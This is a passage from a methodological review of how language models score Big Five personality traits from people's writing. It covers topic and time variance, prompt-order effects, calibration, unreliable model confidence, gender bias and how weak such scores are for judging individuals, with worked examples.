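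For every 10% of a message that the polisher changed, the toxicity signal fell by 9.7 points and the politeness signal by 7.8, while irony, empathy and the general positive or negative tone lost less than one point each. Agreeableness is therefore probably the trait most at risk, since rudeness is one of the clearest signs of low agreeableness in writing, but Chen and Chen did not test this. A polisher that changed only about 10% of the words left nearly all the signals intact, so a spelling check is little cause for worry.

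In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), asking a chatbot to preserve the writer's voice made the changes smaller, but the rewriting still tended to remove contractions, first-person words and function words (such as "the" and "of"), which word-count methods depend on. The writer's own opinion is also a weak check on whether a text reflects their style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited model-written drafts until they were satisfied. The results stayed closer to the model's style, yet the participants thought they represented their own style just as well as their unaided writing did.

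The share of writing that is AI-assisted depends on where the text comes from. Chen and Chen cite estimates that by late 2024 about 18% of complaints to a US financial regulator showed signs of AI assistance, as did about 38% of posts on Medium and Quora, but under 3% on Reddit. The Facebook posts used by Peters and Matz and by Marengo and colleagues all date from before ChatGPT, so their accuracy figures include no AI-polished writing and may overstate how accurately a model would score messages written today.

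Judgments become less reliable as more writers use an AI assistant, mainly for the writers who use one. In a simulation by Chen and Chen, a ranking of senders by toxicity got worse as more of them polished their messages with an assistant. When half did, the ranking found 73% of the most hostile senders who had written unaided, but only 6% of those who had polished. Anyone collecting text should ask for unedited drafts or, failing that, record who had help. Text from before late 2022 avoids the problem but is older evidence about the person.

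### A test with several topics per writer

Anyone who plans to score people from texts on different topics can measure how much the topic affects the scores. The same people write about the same set of assigned topics, unaided and at similar length, and a model scores each text in a separate session with the same prompt. Thirty writers and four or five topics would be a sensible minimum. The smaller table below uses invented extraversion scores to show the arithmetic.

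| Writer | Holiday post | Work email | Complaint | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colm | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Anna | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ruth | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Dev | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Ruth's scores range from 1 to 5, while the writers' averages range only from 2 to 4. We calculate mean squares to find out how much of the variance comes from the writers, how much from the topics, and how much from neither.

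- **Writers.** The averages are 1 below, 0, 0 and 1 above the overall average of 3. The squares add up to 2. Multiplying by the three texts per writer and dividing by one less than the number of writers gives 2 × 3 / 3 = 2.
- **Topics.** The squares again add up to 2. Multiplying by the four writers and dividing by one less than the number of topics gives 2 × 4 / 2 = 4.
- **Leftover.** If writer and topic simply added up, Ruth would get 4, 3 and 2, because her average is 3 and the topics sit 1 above, at and 1 below the overall average. She got 5, 3 and 1, so she is off by 1 twice. Anna is too, and the others fit exactly. The squares add up to 4, and dividing by 3 × 2 gives 0.67.

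The averages contain some of the leftover variation, so we subtract it before working out the variances. The variance is (2 − 0.67) / 3 = 0.44 for writers, (4 − 0.67) / 4 = 0.83 for topics and 0.67 for the leftover. Topics therefore account for 43% of the total of 1.94, writers for 23% and the leftover for 34%. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) uses the same method to separate the disagreements between seven language models from the differences between the calls they scored.

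Generalizability theory is a way to estimate how far a score would hold under other conditions that a researcher considers equally acceptable. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on applying it to language models, distinguishes variation that reorders people from variation that moves everyone up or down together. Topic variance doesn't affect the ranking when everyone writes about the same topic, because it moves all their scores together, but it does affect the ranking when they write about different topics.

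| What each person wrote | Calculation | Share due to the writers |
|---|---|---|
| One text, same topic for all | 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.67) | 0.40 |
| One text, topics differ | 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.83 + 0.67) | 0.23 |
| Three texts, same three topics for all | 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.22) | 0.67 |
| Three texts, topics differ | 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.28 + 0.22) | 0.47 |

In this example, one text per person on a shared topic is almost as good as three per person on uncontrolled topics. If nobody can control the topics, mixing them still helps. The authorship survey describes an experiment in which researchers drew the same amount of text per author from several topics instead of one. The program then recognised authors better on a new topic in all 24 comparisons.

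The leftover part could mean that Ruth really is outgoing among friends and withdrawn when annoyed, or that the model misread one text. Having each person write twice on every topic would separate the two, since a real reaction to complaining should show up in both complaints. The topics also have to be assigned, because if people pick their own, some of what the calculation attributes to the topic will be personality.

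*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest large-scale study to this test. It used posts by 1,667 Reddit users, one from each of three communities per user, with a median length of 186 words. Two programs extracted features from each post, and GPT-4o used these to answer the Big Five and other questionnaires as the author would. Only 26% to 28% of the variance in the scores came from differences between people. Harry and colleagues attribute the remaining 72% to 74% to the person's state in each setting.

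That overstates the role of the setting, because their calculation does not separate state from measurement error. They argue against noise partly because the share was nearly the same on all 26 scales, but errors of similar size on every scale would also produce that result. More worrying, the two versions of the scores for the same post had an average correlation of only 0.06 on the same scale. The researchers attribute this to calibration, but a difference in level or spread would not lower a correlation. The 72% to 74% is better read as an upper limit on what the setting could explain.

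Subtracting each community's average score should have raised the share of the variation in scores that was between people if some communities pushed everyone's scores up or down. The share instead fell from 27.3% to 26.6%. This is mild evidence against a large community effect shared by everyone, but 604 of the 645 communities had fewer than ten posts, and an average of so few posts consists largely of the scores it is meant to correct.

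No published study appears to have run the test with assigned topics on late-2026 models. The Czech letter dataset has the right design, but Derner and colleagues scored the letters with GPT-3.5 and compared the scores with questionnaires instead of splitting the variance. Scoring those 620 letters again with a current model would be an easy way to start.

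## What happens when the writing is recent or from one period

Even if Ruth wrote about the same topics all year, her scores could depend on when she wrote. People use the word "recency" for three problems. If the text covers only the last few days, a passing state can look like a trait, and the remedy is to include writing from more weeks. If Ruth wrote the text long before she filled in the questionnaire, she may have changed in between, and the remedy is to match the dates. The model may also give extra weight to whatever comes last in a long prompt, which is usually the newest message. Changing the order or scoring the text in parts helps with this.

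### One busy week

A model rated an interview participant 4.5 for extraversion after a very sociable week, although the participant's self-report was 2.0. The model may also have made a different error on the same transcript. According to Zhu and colleagues, it inferred high conscientiousness from finished assignments and planned activities, although the participant also mentioned waking up late and feeling disorganised. Writing from more weeks might have corrected the extraversion score, but it would probably have helped less with conscientiousness, because the transcript already contained evidence against a high score and the model gave it too little weight.

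Psychologists argued for decades about how much a single week reveals about a person. Some held that people act according to their traits, and others that the situation mostly determines behaviour, since the same person can be loud at a party and quiet in a seminar. In *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, Fleeson (2004) concluded that both sides were right. Fleeson describes a trait as a distribution of states: everyone acts in a wide range of ways, but each person's range has its own centre.

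The evidence came from people who carried handheld computers for a few weeks and rated their current behaviour several times a day. A typical person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to the next than average behaviour varied between people. A later paper by Fleeson and Gallagher, quoted in *How Stable, Really?*, found that the typical person "routinely and regularly expressed most levels of most states". Yet when Fleeson compared people's averages for one week with their averages for another, the correlation was typically around 0.9.

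The Spearman-Brown formula shows how both findings can be true. In *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality*, more than 900 people rated their current behaviour over six days. Differences between people accounted for only 16% of the variance in extraversion, and for 26% in neuroticism and agreeableness. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites a similar range, 18% to 33%. One moment has a reliability of about 0.16 as a measure of someone's usual extraversion. The average of ten moments would have a reliability of 0.66, and the average of 35 moments, or five a day for a week, would have a reliability of 0.87.

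So one week can be enough, but only if the record covers it evenly. Fleeson's participants reported on whatever they were doing, whereas Ruth wrote about a leaving do, a choir party and an open day, and left out the hours she spent alone at her desk. The 0.9 correlation is also a generous benchmark, because the weeks were close together and people rated themselves in both, so a habit of giving high or low ratings would raise it.

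The number of separate occasions in a text sample therefore matters at least as much as the number of words. Thirty short messages from thirty different days are probably better evidence of a trait than a long account of one day, which fits Haber's finding on consecutive messages. Judging extraversion may require the most occasions, since it varied most within people. The rating scales could partly explain that variation, because "quiet – talkative" changes more easily from hour to hour than "distrustful – trusting".

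Singh, Varadarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Auto-Encoding and Large Language Model Representations*, tested how much it helps to have more weeks of writing. They followed 120 American service workers over two years, in up to six 14-day bursts. Three times a day, an app asked them to describe how they were feeling in two or three sentences. They also rated how pleasant their feelings were. These ratings correlated at 0.31 between single reports and 0.72 between bursts.

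The team then used several models to predict the workers' questionnaire scores from either one burst of writing (about 1,300 tokens) or everything a person had written (about 4,300 tokens). The table gives the correlations between predicted and self-reported scores for Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with zero-shot prompting.

| Trait | Two weeks of text | All text |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.05 | 0.07 |
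| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Extraversion | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Neuroticism | 0.43 | 0.49 |

The average correlation rose from 0.25 with two weeks of text to 0.32 with all of it. Some of that gain may have come from averaging each person's questionnaire answers across bursts of data collection in the all-text comparison, which made the answers a more stable measure. When the prompt included a few examples, the correlation for extraversion fell from 0.32 with two weeks of text to 0.25 with all of it. With 120 people, changes of this size could be due to chance. The correlation for openness stayed near zero however much text the model had, perhaps because people who describe how they feel seldom mention ideas or art.

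### Writing from another year

The main benchmark for how stable text-based personality scores are over time predates today's language models. In *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language*, Park, Schwartz and colleagues (2014) trained a statistical program on the Facebook updates of 66,732 people who had taken a Big Five questionnaire, and tested it on 4,824 others. They divided the second group's updates into four six-month periods, from July 2009 to June 2011, and scored each person separately for every period in which they had written at least 1,000 words.

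The correlation between scores from consecutive periods averaged 0.70. It was 0.62 for neuroticism, 0.65 for agreeableness, 0.72 for extraversion, 0.74 for openness and 0.76 for conscientiousness. The average fell to about 0.65 for periods with another period between them, and to 0.61 between the first period and the last.

These figures can be used to roughly separate change over time from noise. Suppose each period's score has a reliability of R, and the correlation between what the scores measure at two times is multiplied by s for every six months between them. Neighbouring periods should then correlate at R × s, and the first and last at R × s³. The observed correlations of 0.70 and 0.61 give an s of about 0.93 and an R of about 0.75. With these values, periods two steps apart should correlate at 0.65, which matches the data.

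Even two samples from the same months would correlate at only about 0.75, and each extra half-year between them lowers the correlation by about 7%. Within these two years, limited text reduced agreement more than the passage of time did.

The same rate gives a rough estimate of how much a date gap lowers agreement with a questionnaire. Park and colleagues' scores had an average correlation of 0.38 with self-report. If that figure applied to writing from the same months as the questionnaire, the correlation for writing from 18 months earlier would be about 0.31. The real loss may be smaller, since some of what changes in people's updates is their subject matter and not their personality. The calculation is based on two years of data, so it can't be extended to writing from before ChatGPT, which is now at least four years old.

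Questionnaire answers also shift over time. Among the service workers, correlations between answers from different bursts ranged from 0.62 for agreeableness to 0.81 for extraversion. Comparing writing with a questionnaire from a different period is therefore an imperfect test, whichever came first. The simplest solution is to have people fill in the questionnaire during the months that the text covers.

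The Facebook figures may be too high. The longest comparison includes only 331 people, all of whom wrote a lot in both periods. The correlations also reflect whatever the program picked up about age and gender, which change little or predictably in two years. Marengo and colleagues adjusted for both and found weaker agreement between two years of posts, but the adjustment may not explain the whole difference because their models were also not trained on people with known scores.

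A score can also reflect a temporary phase of someone's life. Kulkarni, Kern and colleagues (2018), in *Latent human traits in the language of social media*, repeated the six-month split with five new dimensions, which they derived from the language of 49,139 American Facebook users instead of from questionnaires. Four were fairly stable, but the fifth, which reflected words such as "repost", was not, and the team believes it captured being new to Facebook. Scores from a single period would not have shown that this dimension was unstable.

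### What comes last in the prompt

No published experiment appears to have put one person's dated writing in different orders and compared the personality scores. Zhu and colleagues came closest with a repeat test that shuffled the interview segments between runs. Agreement between runs was lowest for agreeableness, with an ICC of 0.81. If that figure describes the average of three runs, as in the preprint, the ICC for single runs would be only about 0.59. The test doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from the order, because runs also differ by chance. It also doesn't show whether the model gave more weight to the beginning or the end of the text.

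Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, tested the direction of the effect on much shorter material, using a design based on a 1946 experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch. The same six adjectives, three favourable and three unfavourable, described both candidates in each of 200 pairs of imaginary job candidates. One candidate's list began with the favourable words and the other's ended with them. Three models rated each candidate separately, from 1 to 5, on whether to offer an interview.

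| Model | Same score for both | Higher score with favourable words last | Higher score with favourable words first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.5% | 23% | 9.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.5% | 17.5% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39.5% | 59% | 1.5% |

Random variation between runs would have favoured each order about equally, so these lopsided results suggest that later words counted for more. But when both candidates appeared in one prompt, GPT-4o chose the one whose favourable words came first in 65.5% of pairs. Gemini split evenly and Claude refused to choose. The task setup can therefore change the direction of the effect. Six adjectives are also very different from a year of messages, and newer models may behave differently.

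Other research finds that the effect of order varies. In *CAPE* (2025), changing the order of questionnaire statements shifted the personality profiles that Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B produced for themselves, but not those of two GPT models. In *New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-being* (2026), moving sentences between posts changed how accurately a small trained model detected depression on some test sets but not on others. Moving single sentences can damage the meaning of a post, so a test of order should keep each message whole.

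Putting the newest messages last in a prompt may tilt a personality score towards them. Only testing the model in use can show how large the tilt is, or even in which direction it goes.

### The date-split test

Anyone who knows when each writing sample was written can check for all of this. The test works best with at least 30 writers, but the last step is also useful for one person.

1. Take one kind of writing, such as messages to friends, and split it by date into periods with at least 1,000 words each. Four quarters of a year are a good start.
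2. Score each period in a separate session, using the same prompt and model version, and average several runs.
3. Correlate the periods' scores across writers.
4. Deal each writer's messages at random into the same number of parts, score those, and correlate them too. Random parts contain writing from every season, so if they agree better than the dated parts do, the difference is probably due to time.
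5. Put all of a writer's messages into one prompt with the oldest first, then with the newest first, then in several random orders. Also rerun one order unchanged to see how much the score moves by chance.

Suppose Ruth's message about the choir is the latest in a year of messages. The extraversion scores below are invented.

| Text | Words | Extraversion |
|---|---|---|
| Latest week only | 50 | 4.0 |
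| January to March | 1,300 | 2.8 |
| April to June | 1,100 | 3.2 |
| July to September | 1,200 | 3.0 |
| October to December | 1,400 | 3.4 |
| Average of the four quarters | 5,000 | 3.1 |
| Whole year in one prompt, oldest first | 5,000 | 3.5 |
| Whole year in one prompt, newest first | 5,000 | 3.0 |
| Whole year in one prompt, average of ten random orders | 5,000 | 3.2 |

If reruns of the same order differ by about 0.1, the 0.5 gap between the oldest-first and newest-first orders is too large to be chance. The model seems to give extra weight to the end of the prompt, where the choir party appears in the oldest-first version.

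The score to report as Ruth's trait is 3.1, along with the dates it covers and the range across quarters, 2.8 to 3.4. It weights every season equally, and the choir message can have a large effect on only one quarter. The 4.0 is an estimate of how outgoing Ruth was last week, and 50 words are weak evidence even for that.

The two scores are consistent. If Ruth's weekly scores average 3.1 with a standard deviation of 0.7, and are roughly normally distributed, she will score 4 or higher in about one week in ten, or about five weeks a year. Someone who judges her from her latest message may be reading one from those weeks.

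The average would be misleading if the quarterly scores had been 2.4, 2.8, 3.3 and 3.9, which also average 3.1 but rise steadily. It would then be better to report all four scores and look for a reason for the rise. Ruth may have become more outgoing, or she may have changed jobs, started writing to a different friend or begun polishing her messages with a chatbot. A model update can't be the reason, because the same version scored all four quarters.

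## What a score says about one person

Suppose a model gives Ruth 3.1 for extraversion on repeated runs, a second model gives a similar score, and her messages from other seasons score about the same. How well 3.1 describes her still depends on the correlation between the model's scores and self-report, which is measured across a whole group of writers. Applying that correlation to Ruth takes two assumptions. The first is that the model's scores and the questionnaire scores both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. The second is that the relation is linear, so that each extra point from the model goes with the same average rise on the questionnaire, and that people scatter equally widely around that average at every level.

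### From the group to Ruth

If model and questionnaire scores have a correlation of 0.30, roughly what Peters and Matz got from Facebook updates, people whom the model scores one standard deviation above the mean will average only 0.30 standard deviations above the mean on the questionnaire. Their questionnaire scores will still vary around that average, with a standard deviation √(1 − r²), or 0.95, times that of the whole population. The text therefore reduces the uncertainty about one person's score by only about 5%.

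On the BFI-2 scale of 1 to 5, adults averaged 3.23 for extraversion, with a standard deviation of 0.80. Before anyone reads Ruth's messages, the best guess for her is 3.23, and there is a 95% chance that her own answers would put her between about 1.7 and 4.8. If a model then places her one standard deviation above the average writer, the best guess rises to 3.47 and the range becomes 2.0 to 5.0, which is still three points wide on a scale that spans four.

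Often the question is only which of two people is more outgoing. If the model's scores and the questionnaire's have a correlation of r, the model puts two random people in the right order with probability 0.5 + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians. The difference between the two people on the model's scale and their difference on the questionnaire's behave like measurements of one randomly pointing arrow along two lines, which stand at an angle of arccos(r) to each other. The order is wrong when one measurement is positive and the other negative, which happens in a fraction arccos(r)/180° of cases. With no correlation, the angle is 90° and the model gets half the pairs wrong. At a correlation of 0.30, the angle is 72.5° and it gets 40% wrong.

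The table also gives the share of people in the model's top tenth who are in the questionnaire's top tenth, which is the figure that matters for screening. The 0.42 is the correlation that Ringwald and colleagues found for psychological problems in diaries, and the other rows are for comparison.

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Remaining uncertainty | Two random people in the right order | Model's top tenth who belong there |
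|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No information | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.12 | Ordinary chats with an assistant | 99% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.30 | Facebook updates | 95% | 60% | 22% |
| 0.42 | Daily diaries, psychological problems | 91% | 64% | 28% |
| 0.56 | A friend or partner fills in the questionnaire | 83% | 69% | 36% |
| 0.80 | The same questionnaire eight weeks later | 60% | 80% | 56% |

At a correlation of 0.30, a model that picks the 100 most extraverted of 1,000 writers will get 22 right and 78 wrong. Gardner and Neufeld (2013) reached the same 22% by a similar calculation in *What the Correlation Coefficient Really Tells Us About the Individual*. They also calculated the chance that someone falls in the same tenth on both measures. At 0.30, that chance is between 10% and 14% for anyone outside the top and bottom tenths, compared with 10% by guessing.

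Middle scores are the least informative. *What Correlations Mean for Individual People* (Mõttus, 2022) divides people into thirds on each of two correlated measures. With a correlation of 0.25, someone in the top third on one measure has a 44% chance of being in the top third on the other and a 24% chance of being in the bottom third. Someone in the middle third on one has a 34% chance of being in the middle third on the other, compared with 33% by chance. By this method, a person whom a model scores in the top third is more likely than not to be in the top third on the other measure only when the correlation is above about 0.40.

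A stricter cut-off makes the picks somewhat more accurate but misses many more of the people sought. In another of Mõttus's examples, also with a correlation of 0.25, the aim is to find people in the top quarter on the outcome. Picking only the top twentieth of scores, instead of the top quarter, raises the share of correct picks from 36% to 44% but lowers the share of the people sought who get picked from 36% to 9%.

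Real scores depart from the assumptions. Mõttus finds that the percentages change little when the distributions are not bell-shaped, but a model that returns whole numbers creates ties. If it gives 300 people out of 1,000 a 4 and only 40 a 5, picking the top tenth means choosing 60 of the 4s at random. Correcting for noise in the questionnaire makes little difference. With a reliability of 0.8, the correlation rises from 0.30 to 0.34 and the 22% becomes 23%.

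### Right order, wrong level

None of these figures depends on whether the scores are at the right level, because r does not reflect it.

Piastra and Catellani found a case where the level of the scores was far off. Their main data were stream-of-consciousness essays that 2,347 psychology students wrote between 1997 and 2004. The students had taken different questionnaires in different years, so Piastra and Catellani converted all the results to one scale from −0.5 to +0.5. They told GPT-4o to act as a social psychologist and score each writer on that scale. They set the temperature to zero and fixed the seed, but the scores still varied slightly between runs, so they averaged four runs. Adding questionnaire items or lists of adjectives to the prompt made almost no difference.

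The ratings here are converted to a scale from 1 to 5. The students rated their own neuroticism at 2.96 on average, and GPT-4o rated it at 4.50. GPT-4o's ratings also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.44 against the students' 0.80. Yet their correlation with self-report was 0.28, the highest of the five traits. Neuroticism would therefore look like GPT-4o's best trait to someone comparing correlations, even though the gap in average ratings would make the model seem useless at judging it.

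A local sample of people who have both a text and a questionnaire can correct the level:

corrected score = questionnaire average + r × (questionnaire SD ÷ model SD) × (model score − model average)

SD is the standard deviation. For a student whom GPT-4o scored at 4.9, the formula gives 2.96 + 0.28 × (0.80 ÷ 0.44) × 0.4, or about 3.2. The 4.9 looked like severe anxiety, but 3.2 is a little above average.

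The raw neuroticism scores had a typical error (root mean square) of 1.73 points. Subtracting the shift alone reduces it to 0.80, and the full formula reduces it to 0.77. Giving every student the local average, without using the essays, would also produce an error of 0.80. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from knowing that average, and the essays account for the remaining 0.03.

Stretching GPT-4o's scores until they spread as widely as the students' own would raise the error to 0.96. When the evidence is weak, the best guesses stay close to the average, and here they would have a standard deviation of only about 0.23. GPT-4o's scores were less spread out than the questionnaire scores, but still almost twice as spread out as the evidence justified. Stretching them makes sense only when someone wants a realistic spread of scores for a whole group and accepts larger errors for each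 person.

Other studies show different distortions, so a correction borrowed from one of them could make a person's score less accurate. On the same essays, GPT-4o's conscientiousness scores were spread more widely than the students' own. In their preprint, Zhu and colleagues found that models avoided the neutral 3 on questionnaire statements and favoured the extremes. Peters and Matz found that both of their models scored people too low on conscientiousness and agreeableness and too high on neuroticism, but GPT-3.5 scored extraversion too low and GPT-4 too high.

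About 100 local people are enough to correct a large shift in scores. The slope is harder to estimate, since a correlation of 0.28 in 100 people has a 95% confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.45. With 400 people, the interval is 0.19 to 0.37. The formula is a straight line, so it leaves everyone's rank unchanged. It has to be recalculated for each new prompt, model or kind of text.

### What a model's confidence is worth

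Some texts reveal more about personality than others, so a model that could identify its more accurate scores would be far more useful than its average correlation suggests. Piastra and Catellani tested whether GPT-4o could do this by having it rate its confidence in each score from 0 to 1, for the essays and for the tweets of 294 people.

| Trait | Essays: correlation | Essays: average confidence | Tweets: correlation | Tweets: average confidence |
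|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.25 | 0.71 | −0.03 | 0.79 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Extraversion | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Agreeableness | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Neuroticism | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.70 |

On the tweets, GPT-4o's confidence was highest for extraversion and openness, the two traits on which it did worst. Its confidence in its openness scores was higher for the tweets, where those scores were unrelated to self-report, than for the essays.

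Five traits are too few to show whether GPT-4o's confidence tracks its accuracy, so Piastra and Catellani also compared individual essay scores. The high-confidence scores were higher on average than the full set and slightly less accurate. GPT-4o's confidence ratings seem to reflect how strongly a trait came across rather than how likely the score was to be right. But part of the drop in accuracy comes from measuring it as distance from the questionnaire score. GPT-4o rated neuroticism far too high, so its highest neuroticism scores were bound to be among the furthest off. Checking whether the high-confidence scores correlate more strongly with the questionnaire scores would avoid this problem.

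Language models' stated confidence is also a weak guide outside personality judgments. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), which works with the small open model Gemma 3 4B, describes it as systematically uninformative. On questions where the model's stated confidence was close to chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, simple classifiers trained on its internal activity scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. People who use a commercial model through its website cannot see that activity.

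In *AI YOU Town*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) try to correct the model's confidence from outside the model. Their system estimates a user's traits from text and updates the estimates as more text arrives, giving more weight to observations with higher stated confidence. They tested it with GPT-5.4 and other models on Reddit posts and on the same collection of student essays.

They measured calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.4's gap was 0.11 on Reddit and 0.33 on the essays. Their system cut it to 0.07 and 0.21, but the personality scores hardly improved. The essay labels were yes or no, coded 1 and 0, so a program that always answered 0.5 would have an average error of 0.50. GPT-5.4's average error was 0.45 with the plain prompt and 0.44 with the full system. GPT-5.4 is much newer than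 GPT-4o, but it did little better with one essay per person.

The system also replaces the single score with a set of possible scores, using a method called conformal prediction. It works in three steps:

1. Take people whose real scores are known, and record how much probability the system gave to each person's correct answer.
2. Find the cut-off that would have kept the correct answer for 90% of them.
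3. For a new person, list every answer whose probability is above that cut-off.

If new people resemble the first group, about nine in ten of these sets will contain the right answer. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, between 92% and 98% did, but the sets had to include 2.3 to 2.9 answers on average. A set of 2.9 answers would rule out almost nothing on a three-level scale and would cover more than half of a five-level scale. A set that wide accurately describes what can be learned about someone from a short text, and a reader is less likely to misread "somewhere from 2 to 4" than "3.1".

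The system can also return no score when it finds too little evidence. This is useful if the people it skips are the ones it would have scored wrongly, which can be checked by forcing a score for them in a trial run. Refusals are a poor substitute, because only a refusal for lack of context relates to the quality of the evidence. Di Cursi and colleagues report that GPT-4 often refused or evaded the task because of its safety rules, while smaller models sometimes refused on the grounds that they had too little context or that the task was outside their scope.

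### Men, women and age

A shift in scores does the most harm when it differs between groups, because it then changes how people rank as well as their scores. Peters and Matz compared the scores of the 631 women and 369 men in their sample.

In their own answers, women scored slightly higher than men on agreeableness and clearly higher on neuroticism. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored women higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, but their neuroticism scores did not differ significantly between men and women. Estimates from the paper's test statistics put the agreeableness gap at about 0.15 standard deviations in the self-reports and about 0.89 in either model's scores. The self-reported neuroticism gap was about 0.43.

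Model scores ranked people about equally well among women and among men, and their correlations with self-report did not differ significantly between the two groups. The overall correlations also did not change significantly when Peters and Matz put each gender's scores on its own scale. With groups of this size, a difference between the men's and women's correlations would have to reach about 0.12 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate one.

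The models' scores become a problem when men and women are ranked together. If scores are normally distributed and equally spread within each gender, women would make up about 69% of the most agreeable tenth of this sample by participants' own answers, slightly above their 63% share of the whole sample. By the models' scores, they would make up about 91%, and the top tenth would include around one woman in seven but only about one man in 38.

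Putting each gender on its own scale removes this distortion, but it also removes the real difference between the genders. If the local sample is large enough, it is better to fit the correction formula separately for each gender, which keeps any gap found in the questionnaire scores.

The age results are less clear. Peters and Matz split the sample at its median age. The average age was 24, so "older" mostly means people in their mid-twenties and above, and the results are not evidence about people of 60. Older users rated themselves as more open, more conscientious and less neurotic. Both models also rated older users as more conscientious and less neurotic, but they rated them as more agreeable too, which the users' self-ratings did not support. GPT-3.5 made larger errors for older users on openness and conscientiousness and smaller ones on agreeableness, while GPT-4's errors did not differ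 by age. As with gender, the correlations did not differ significantly between age groups.

Peters and Matz could not tell whether the gender differences came from stereotypes in the models' training data or from real differences in how men and women write on Facebook. The correction is the same either way, but differences caused by stereotypes would probably also appear when the models judge other kinds of text, while differences caused by how people write on Facebook might not.

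### When a profile feels right

Someone who has no questionnaire to compare with may show Ruth her profile and ask whether it fits. She will probably say yes, because people tend to accept a description of themselves as accurate when it is vague, flattering or true of almost everyone. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect. In a classroom demonstration, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality sketch, and on average they rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5.

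AI predictions are open to the same effect. In an experiment reported in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), participants were given made-up predictions about themselves that they believed came from an AI. They found the predictions more valid, personal, reliable and useful when they were positive.

People's ratings of how accurate their own personality scores are can reveal little about whether the scores are right. In a study by Matšenas and colleagues, 33 participants rated their scores from conversations and from a questionnaire as about equally accurate, although the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.38 to 0.58. Mõttus calculates that at a correlation of 0.50, about half of people fall in a different third of the distribution on the second measure than on the first. Many participants must therefore have accepted two scores that disagreed.

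People who thought their questionnaire scores were accurate also tended to think the model's scores were accurate. Both sets of scores may have been good, or some people may simply be generous raters, and this design can't distinguish between the two explanations. The format of the results may also have made the scores seem more accurate. A score of 70 out of 100 for openness sounds precise, but few people know the average, so almost anyone who thinks of themselves as fairly open can accept it.

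A better test is to show each person two profiles, their own and another participant's, without saying which is which. Someone who can't recognise a description of themselves has a 50% chance of choosing correctly. With 33 people, at least 23 would have to choose correctly for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The other participant should be of the same gender and a similar age, or people may choose correctly by recognising traits typical of their gender or age group.

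Ratings from people who know the writer are another check, because those people are less likely than the writer to be flattered by the result. Peters and Matz had ratings for 68 of their Facebook users from friends who had filled in a ten-item questionnaire about them. GPT-4's scores had an average correlation of 0.28 with the friends' ratings, close to the 0.30 between the friends' ratings and the users' own answers. With only 68 people, the true figure for GPT-4 could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.48.

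## Using the scores in evaluations

A personality score that reveals little about an individual writer can still be useful as part of an average. Researchers comparing groups of writers and developers comparing versions of a chatbot mostly need averages, and chance errors affect an average much less than a single score.

### Averages over many people

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people who sing in choirs are more extraverted than people who don't. If the singers average 0.4 standard deviations higher on a questionnaire, a study with 100 people in each group has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a model scores people's messages instead, and its scores correlate with the questionnaire at r = 0.30, the difference shrinks to about 0.30 × 0.4, or 0.12 standard deviations. The same chance of detecting it then requires about 1,100 people in each group, because the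 number needed grows with 1 / r². Giving that many people a questionnaire would be a lot of work, but scoring their messages is much easier if the text already exists.

Averaging singers' scores doesn't make any individual score more reliable. The average is usable because some scores are too high and others too low, and these errors mostly cancel. An error that shifts every score in the same direction does not cancel. For example, singers write about concerts and rehearsals, and a model might count each mention as a sign of sociability, although many quiet people sing. If this added 0.30 standard deviations to every singer's score, the average would also be 0.30 standard deviations too high.

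| People in each group | Real difference, as the model's scores show it | Typical chance error | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 1,100 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 100,000 | 0.12 | 0.004 | 0.30 |

With 100,000 people in each group, the researcher would measure a difference of 0.42 very precisely, but most of that difference would be bias. For example, Peters and Matz found that the models exaggerated the gender gap in agreeableness, and adding more Facebook users would only have made the estimate of the exaggerated gap more precise.

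A bias that raises everyone's score equally doesn't affect a comparison between two groups, because it disappears when the researcher subtracts one group's average from the other's. It does affect a comparison between the singers and published questionnaire averages. In the study by Matšenas and colleagues, the model's average for extraversion differed significantly from the questionnaire's, although extraversion had the highest correlation of any trait.

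The researcher can check for bias by giving a questionnaire to a random sample of each group and recalibrating each group's scores separately. But in the choir example, 100 questionnaires per group would be enough to answer the question without any text scores. Scoring text instead of using a questionnaire makes most sense when nobody can ask the writers, or when there are dozens of groups and the researcher can check only a few.

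### What to report

Low and colleagues list the properties that psychologists expect of a test and give an example of each for text models. The table below adapts their list to personality scores.

| Property | What to report |
|---|---|
| Concurrent validity | Correlation with a questionnaire from the same weeks |
| Prospective and retrospective validity | Whether scores predict later behaviour, and whether they fit known facts about the person's past |
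| Convergent and discriminant validity | Correlation of each score with every trait on the questionnaire |
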